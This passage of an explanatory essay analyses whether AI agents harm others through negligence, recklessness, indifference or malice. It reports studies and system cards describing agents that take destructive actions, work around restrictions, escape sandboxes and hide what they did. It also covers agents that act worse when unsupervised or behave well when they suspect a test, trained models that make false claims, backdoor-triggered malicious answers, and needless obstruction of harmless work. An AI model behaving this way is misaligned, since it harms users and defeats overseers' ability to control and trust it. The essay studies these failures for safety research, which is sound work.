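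Training can reward a program for doing harm. Suppose a program can give up 2 points to make its rival lose 10. This lowers its score by 2 if its trainers count only its own points, but raises its score by 8 if they count its lead over the rival. Macé and colleagues therefore suggest selecting programs on absolute performance and using fewer games in which one side can win only if the other loses. They also suggest filtering vengeful examples out of the training data and searching for situations that provoke spite.

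That search matters because training may never test a program's worst responses. For example, two programs may cooperate throughout training because each would punish a single betrayal forever. Since neither betrays the other, the punishment never happens, and training never discourages it.

Macé and colleagues are not confident that these measures would work on a program whose goals had already gone wrong. They also want programs to be able to punish uncooperative behaviour sometimes, which makes spite harder to recognise. One possible test is whether a program still punishes when the offender can never offend again and nobody else will hear of the punishment. A program that punishes only to deter would have no reason to do so, but a vengeful one would.

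### What conduct shows about the weight

The decision rule compares the gain with the product of w and q, so conduct alone rarely reveals either value. If a program overtakes blind to save 5 units, with no chance to look first, we can conclude only that its w × q is below 0.005. The careless driver (0.001), a reckless driver with a w of 0.1 (0.002) and the indifferent driver (0) would all overtake. Giving them a chance to look would not separate the careless driver from the indifferent one, because neither would look.

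An examiner can separate w from q by controlling one of them. For example, the examiner can fix q close to 1 by showing headlights at a simulated bend, and the careless driver then stops. The examiner could also offer the program a separate bet on whether a car is coming. The odds it accepts would reveal its q, if it takes the bet seriously and has no other stake in the answer.

Some tests cannot reveal a negative weight on another agent's reward. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) estimates social value orientation moment by moment from how two agents move as their paths cross. Nobody in the task can gain by reducing the other's reward, so negative values never appear and a malicious agent would look merely selfish.

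An agent may also have no single w. A programmer can read the weight in a hand-written utility function, but a language model has no line of code that sets it. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that the regard Anthropic's Claude showed for other agents' welfare changed with the recipient's label and the way the task framed Claude's role. Claude and Google's Gemini also showed more regard for models from their own families. An examiner would have to measure w separately for each kind of recipient and situation.

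### Harm as a means, and harm that would happen anyway

Even a perfectly measured w leaves out some of what matters morally. In the trolley problem, diverting the trolley and pushing the bystander both kill one person to save five, so the rule treats them alike for any w. Similarly, an assistant could freeze a bystander, using the harm as a means, or fail to help one who is trapped in a corner. A weight on the bystander's loss of control treats these cases the same if the losses are equal. A programmer could add a penalty for harms that the agent intends, using a test like Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's, but someone would then have to justify how much more intended harms should count than unintended ones.

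A weight on outcomes also gives a program no reason to avoid causing a harm that will happen anyway. In an example from *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation* (Herlau, 2022), a camper can choose a safe site worth 10 points or an easier one worth 20, where his campfire will burn down the forest. A forest fire subtracts 100 points, but an arsonist will burn the forest down whatever the camper does. The safe site therefore scores −90 and the unsafe one −80, so a program that maximises its score learns to choose the unsafe site.

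Herlau penalizes the program for the fire only if its own action was a cause. He tests this by asking what would have happened without the arsonist, so the unsafe campfire counts as a cause even though the forest would have burned anyway. The safe site now scores 10 and the unsafe one still scores −80, so the program camps safely. By the same approach, Jones would be to blame for poisoning Smith, even though Black would otherwise have had Smith shot. A person has to draw the causal diagram in advance, which is easy for one campsite but much harder for a program that works across the internet.

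### Who decides what counts as harm

Setting w to 1 gives a harm its full weight only if someone has scored the harm correctly. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales, and that good caring coefficients may be hard to find. Kraus and colleagues take their value for a death from accident statistics. Heitzig and Potham avoid assigning values to injuries by counting the goals a person can still reach. But this treats losing a trivial option the same as losing an important one, unless whoever lists the possible goals adjusts for the difference.

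A program that gives full weight to harm to others can still act indifferently if its designer scores that harm too low. If the designer scores a crash on the bend at 100 units instead of 1,000, the expected harm of overtaking falls from 20 to 2, and a program with a w of 1 will overtake to save 5. It drives exactly like a program with a w of 0.1 on the original scale.

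## Whether present AI systems know the risk, care or wish harm

Researchers have to use a language model's answers, actions and internal activity to infer how much weight it gives to other people's losses. Calling an agent reckless requires evidence that it was aware of the risk when it acted, whereas indifference and malice depend on how much the harm counted in its decision, and whether it counted for or against acting. Engineers need this evidence to repair such programs even if, as Ayres and Balkin think, the programs have no intentions.

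### Knowing about a risk and avoiding it

An AI agent, in this field, is usually a language model connected to tools, so that it can change files, send emails or make payments. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, compared what nine models said about risky actions with what they did. They began with simulated tasks in which agents had already done something risky. In one, a user with a nearly full disk asked for help, and the agent deleted files without checking whether they mattered. Tang and colleagues turned 328 such cases into three tests:

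- **Knowledge.** The model reads a short description of the situation and the action, and says whether the action is risky.
- **Identification.** The model reads the detailed record of what the agent did, and says whether it contains a risk.
- **Execution.** The model takes over the task just before the risky step and chooses what to do next. It passes only if another language model gives its choice the highest safety score.

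The models passed more than 98 per cent of the knowledge tests and between 60 and 88 per cent of the identification tests. The best model passed 25.6 per cent of the execution tests, and the average was 13.3 per cent.

Passing the knowledge test does not show that the agents were reckless, because recklessness requires awareness of the particular risk at the time. The careless driver on the bend would also pass. The identification test comes closer to measuring that awareness, but it includes a direct question about whether there is a risk, which may draw the model's attention to something it would have missed while working.

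The design also exaggerates the gap. Every case contained a risk, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100 per cent on the first two tests. The third test had a high pass mark, and the cases came from tasks in which agents had already gone wrong, so the 13 per cent figure does not estimate how often agents act safely in ordinary work.

Adding instructions that reminded the models about safety raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate on the execution test from 18 to 55 per cent and that of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, from 16 to 69. Llama 3.1 70B's rose only from 5 to 17. Tang and colleagues then had a second copy of each model criticise the proposed actions and reject risky ones, which raised their pass rates to 80, 78 and 45 per cent respectively.

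Warnings also improve the behaviour of careless people but not of indifferent people. However, an instruction to be safe reminds the agent that there may be a danger, which raises the believed probability of harm (*q*). It also tells the agent that the user wants the danger avoided, which gives the agent a new reason to avoid it and would look from outside like a higher weight on others' harm (*w*). The experiment cannot separate these two effects.

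These models date from 2023 to early 2025. Among them, the more capable ones were no better at acting safely on risks they could recognize (the correlation was −0.06). More recent tests have checked for awareness in the same run as the action, as the legal definition requires.

### Agents that see the risk and go ahead

Many agents can load "skills", packages of instructions and code that anyone can publish. In *OpenSkillRisk*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) collected 263 skills with hidden dangers from public marketplaces. 139 were malicious, and 124 were dangerous only in some circumstances, for example if the agent exceeded what the user had authorised. The researchers paired each skill with a harmless request that the agent could complete safely, and ran each pair in a sealed environment with fake passwords and imitation online services.

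Liu and colleagues tested fifteen combinations of a model and the software that runs it. Agents took the risky action in 17 to 53 per cent of cases. They then divided these failures according to whether the agent had told the user about the risk. The table gives their figures for a weaker and a stronger model from each of three companies. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of risky actions where the agent had reported the risk.

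| Model | Acted without reporting the risk | Reported the risk but acted | Share of risky actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 36.5% | 2.7% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 16.7% | 2.7% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.7% | 4.2% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.6% | 8.0% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9% | 2.7% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.6% | 5.3% | 30% |

Most failures look like negligence. The stronger models missed far fewer risks, but they went ahead despite a reported risk at least as often as the weaker ones. If that pattern holds, better detection will remove the careless failures first and leave a smaller number that are harder to excuse. The counts are small, though, as a rate of 2.7 per cent is seven cases out of 263 and 8.0 per cent is twenty-one.

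The two categories also do not exactly match negligence and recklessness. Liu and colleagues counted an agent as aware even if it gave its warning only after the damage was done, but an agent that noticed the danger only then was not reckless. They also counted an agent as unaware if it detected the danger but did not mention it. The true proportion of reckless actions could therefore be higher or lower than the table suggests.

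In another experiment that bears on irresponsibility, Liu and colleagues wrote a guide to spotting dangerous skills and gave it to four models. Risky actions fell by only 1 to 4 percentage points when the agents could choose whether to open the guide, but by 11 to 21 points when it was loaded in advance. The agents resembled a driver who could edge out and look but sees no reason to, because an agent that suspects nothing will not open the guide. However, loading the guide in advance also led to more needless obstruction. On 40 harmless skills, the average rate was 22.5 per cent with the guide loaded, compared with 1.9 per cent when it was optional.

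### When the agent must give something up

In those tests, the agent could always finish the job safely. Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026), in *AURA-Eval*, also included situations in which it could not. For instance, an agent asked to switch off household devices can do so safely by leaving the refrigerator and the security camera running, unless the user's request rules that out. They built 1,249 situations from 157 recorded tasks, stopped each at a decision, and had twenty models write their reasoning and their next action.

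The leading models acted unsafely in 5 to 7 per cent of cases when a safe way existed, and in 27 to 40 per cent when none did. Ordinary models with downloadable weights did so in 12 to 22 per cent and 58 to 83 per cent of cases, respectively.

The decision rule can explain this difference. If the agent can finish the task safely, it gives up nothing by avoiding the harm, so even a small positive *w* is enough. If the only safe choice is to leave the request unfulfilled, *w* has to be high enough to outweigh the lost gain. The results fit agents that give some weight to others' harm, but sometimes too little. They are hard to reconcile with general malice, since a malicious agent would prefer the dangerous route even when a safe one was available. An agent with a *w* of exactly 0 would have no reason to prefer either route.

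This is close to Antill's test of whether the agent would take a harmless alternative if it had one. But it does not prove that the models give any weight to harm as such. Training may just have taught them to do a task in the usual way, which tends to be safe, and to finish what they start.

Shang and colleagues also graded the models' written reasoning, from no recognition of the risk to an explicit prediction of its consequences. The leading models generally acted more safely when their reasoning identified the risk as a concern. But Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, acted unsafely about half the time even after predicting the harm. Because it wrote the prediction before choosing the action, this is better evidence of recklessness than a warning given afterwards. The evidence is still imperfect, because a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its action, and the human graders agreed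 on the level of awareness only 64 per cent of the time. Across the models, unsafe actions most often occurred when the model failed to recognise the risk and then did as the user asked.

One result looks more sinister. Shang and colleagues took 86 cases in which a model had acted safely and removed any chance for someone to review the action before it took effect. The model then acted unsafely in 45 of them. When they instead increased the number of people or things affected, the model acted unsafely in 14 of 78 cases where it had acted safely before.

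In the case that Shang and colleagues describe, the user had authorised the sharing of customers' personal data in advance and then become unavailable. The models may have treated that permission as sufficient, and they could no longer check with the user. If so, their behaviour points to misplaced deference more than to contempt for the customers, even though a person who behaves well only under supervision usually does not care. The permission is still a poor excuse, because an agent with proper concern would be more careful when nobody can catch its mistakes.

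### How Anthropic uses the word "reckless"

Anthropic publishes a report, known as a system card, on each major release of its Claude models. The *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all involving earlier versions of the model. Typically, the model worked around a restriction, disrupted other people's work or used other excessive means to complete a difficult task. In rare cases it then tried to hide what it had done.

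The card calls many of these actions reckless. According to a footnote, the term covers cases in which the model appears to ignore explicit or common-sense safety constraints, and Anthropic does not generally mean it to imply anything about the model's reasoning or its assessment of the risk. In legal terms, the word therefore covers negligence as well as recklessness, as it does in Mobileye's rule against cutting in.

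Anthropic measured the problem by giving the model simulated tasks that were hard to finish without damaging side effects, under time pressure and with no human to consult. The final version took destructive actions in 0.3 per cent of cases and was ineffective in another 0.5 per cent, for example because it gave up too soon. The 0.3 per cent figure is a rate of reckless conduct by the footnote's definition, but it doesn't show whether the model was aware of the danger in those cases.

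In June, Anthropic reported in the card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model still sometimes took "reckless or destructive actions". According to a passage from the card quoted on Hacker News, the company's analyses of the model's internal activity indicate that the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive". This makes the use of "reckless" much closer to its legal meaning, because it attributes awareness to the agent.

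The April card already contained evidence of the same kind, so the change is smaller than it looks. Anthropic's researchers searched the model's internal activity for features, which are patterns that tend to appear when the model processes a particular idea. When the model took unwanted actions, they regularly found features for rule violation, security risk and concealment, even if none of these appeared in its written reasoning.

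It is less clear what the model was aware of. In one incident, the researchers found signs that it represented its actions as risky, but no clear evidence that it represented them as wrong. In another, features for evasion and breaking a policy were active, but the output of a tool that translates internal activity into words suggested that the model regarded its workaround as legitimate. Knowing that one is breaking a rule is also not quite the same as being aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, which the Model Penal Code requires for recklessness. An ambulance driver who crosses the centre line knows that she is crossing it, but the risk may be justified.

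The researchers also changed the model's internal activity, a technique called steering. In the first of those incidents, they strengthened a feature associated with unsafe code, and the model described the task as unsafe and refused to continue. When they weakened the same feature, the model did not consider the risky method and used ordinary methods.

This is something like a certainty test inside the model. It checks whether the model stops when its awareness of danger is made strong enough, which an indifferent agent would not do. But the feature seems to carry disapproval along with information, since it resembles the model's internal patterns for disgust and rage. Strengthening it may have raised both the model's aversion to the harm and its sense that harm was likely. In some other settings, a moderate increase made the misconduct more frequent, while a larger one suppressed it.

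Another of the April findings points to inattention. The model was less likely to act destructively when it reasoned first. Strengthening patterns linked to peacefulness and relaxation reduced this reasoning and increased destructive actions, while strengthening patterns linked to frustration, paranoia or caution had the opposite effect. In Yaffe's model, this would be a change in how much the agent attends to the harm (*a*) and need not involve a change in *w*. Yaffe would add that what an agent attends to is partly a sign of what it cares about. These experiments used earlier versions of the model, in which the problems were worse.

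Anthropic speculates that, in the first incident, the model's drive to accomplish the user's goal outweighed its assessment of the risk. If so, the model was reckless in the full sense.

The most recent release seems much better behaved. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test of more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened enclosure, most of which the model could complete only by going outside it. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside in 3.1 per cent of tasks, compared with 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5. (This is a different test from the one in April, with far stronger temptation, so the 3.1 and 0.3 per cent are not comparable.)

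Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted twin, Fable 5.2, also said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, its behaviour does not show whether it cares about people, is indifferent to them or wishes them harm. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively accepts the company's judgment that the risk from misaligned behaviour remains low, but notes that the new model is more capable of acting covertly.

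### Indifference to truth

None of these experiments measures how much a harm counts in a model's decisions. Researchers have come closest with a different kind of unconcern. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, start from an idea of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A liar keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, whereas a bullshitter does not care whether what he says is true. They turn this into an index:

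index = 1 − |r|

Here *r* is the correlation between how likely the model believes a statement is to be true and whether it asserts that statement. The estimate of belief comes from asking the model the question separately, in multiple-choice form.

Suppose a shopping assistant gives each of ten products a 90 per cent chance of being waterproof and each of another ten a 10 per cent chance. If it calls only the first ten waterproof, *r* is 1 and the index is 0. If it calls only the second ten waterproof, *r* is −1 and the index is still 0, because a consistent liar's claims depend on his beliefs as closely as an honest person's do. If it calls five products in each group waterproof, its claims don't depend on its beliefs, so *r* is 0 and the index is 1.

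Liang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method that trains models to give answers people rate highly, raised the index from about 0.38 to 0.67. When the assistant had no information about whether a product had a desirable feature, it claimed that the feature was present in roughly a fifth of its answers before this training and in more than four-fifths afterward. The trainers had rewarded the model for pleasing customers, not for misleading them, but they had left truth out of the goal, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's website designer left out the well-being of the community.

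Unconcern for truth differs from unconcern for people. A kindly doctor who tells every patient that they look well may care a great deal about them, while a swindler with an index of 0 may care about nobody. An assistant that asserts everything may be the purest case of indifference to truth, but the formula gives no result for it because a correlation requires the claims to vary.

An examiner could still adapt the method to harm by measuring, across many cases with similar gains, how likely a model thinks an action is to hurt someone and whether it takes the action. If the model acts less often as the believed probability rises, it gives the harm some weight. If the probability makes no difference, it is indifferent to the harm. If it acts more often when it thinks harm is likelier, it is attracted to the harm. To detect this, the index would have to keep the sign, which Liang and colleagues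 discard. Tang and colleagues' results cannot supply such a measure because they record only whether a model considered an action risky, not how probable it thought the harm was.

### Models that express malice

Researchers have also found internal patterns that are associated with ill will. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues examined several character traits in two small open models in *Persona Vectors* (2025), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. One trait was "evil", which they described as actively seeking to harm and manipulate people and make them suffer, out of malice and hatred. This description is very close to malice in the sense used here, since it makes suffering the aim.

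Researchers instructed a model to be evil and recorded its internal activity as it answered a set of questions, then did the same with an instruction to be good. Subtracting the average activity when instructed to be good from the average when instructed to be evil gives a direction in the model's internal activity, called a persona vector. When they added this vector to a model's activity, the model gave malicious answers without being instructed to. The strength of activity along the vector just before an answer helped predict how malicious the answer would be. Some training data, including sets of wrong answers to mathematics problems, accidentally moved models in the evil direction.

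In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a programming request with insecure code and does not mention the flaw. The training unintentionally changed the model's answers on other subjects. On eight selected open-ended questions, it gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humanity. The original model gave no such answers to these questions.

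The effect disappeared when Betley and colleagues changed the requests so that the user wanted insecure code for a computer security class, so the code alone was not the cause. The assistant in these examples was helping a teacher, whereas in the original ones it put a customer at risk without saying so. The model seems to have learned something about what sort of agent would write such code, and then answered as that agent would.

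### A desire or a role

There is fairly strong evidence that malicious models are playing a role, much as an actor can play Iago without hating the actor who plays Othello. *Persona Vectors* obtained the evil direction by telling a model to be evil, so the direction may represent how a villain talks. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. The model then gave malicious answers only when the phrase was present, whereas people's hatred does not usually depend on a cue like this.

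*The Shadow Self* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 AI agents in situations where nobody had asked for anything harmful. Harmful choices were common, and their rate depended strongly on the persona each agent was given and on whether the situation was presented as real. A settled desire to hurt people should depend much less on such framing, although an agent that expected a test might hide it.

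Writing a hateful sentence also takes a model no effort, whereas the man who poisons his neighbour's roses goes to some trouble to make her miserable. Answers to eight questions do not show that the model would give up anything to see a person suffer, or that it would look for another way if its first attempt failed.

Still, the comparison with an actor may be too comforting. An actor has aims of his own that stop him from using a real knife, but a model whose training has changed its default character may have no other aims. Nobody had told Betley and colleagues' model to play a villain, either. If a role governs what an agent does with real tools, in every setting and to the detriment of its other goals, then the agent's decisions have a negative *w*, and the fact that it is playing a role does not lessen the harm to others.

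To be malicious on Arpaly and Schroeder's definition, the model must want the harm for its own sake, not just as a means to something else, such as continuing a text in character. An experimenter could try to test for this by giving the retrained model a task with real choices, in which the harmful option earns fewer points and nothing suggests playing a villain. The experimenter would then block that option and see whether the model looked for another way to do the same harm. A model that had merely learned to sound malicious would have little reason to look for one.

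The harmful choices that agents make in ordinary work look different. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a hospital is overwhelmed, and an AI system that summarises patients' records proposes sending the records to an outside service because that would be faster. This would leak the records as a side effect. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test, the system intends the speed but not the leak, because it would have no reason to use the outside service if it could work just as fast without it. Whether it is careless, reckless or indifferent depends on whether it considered the patients' privacy, and on what it would have done if it had been certain that someone would be hurt.
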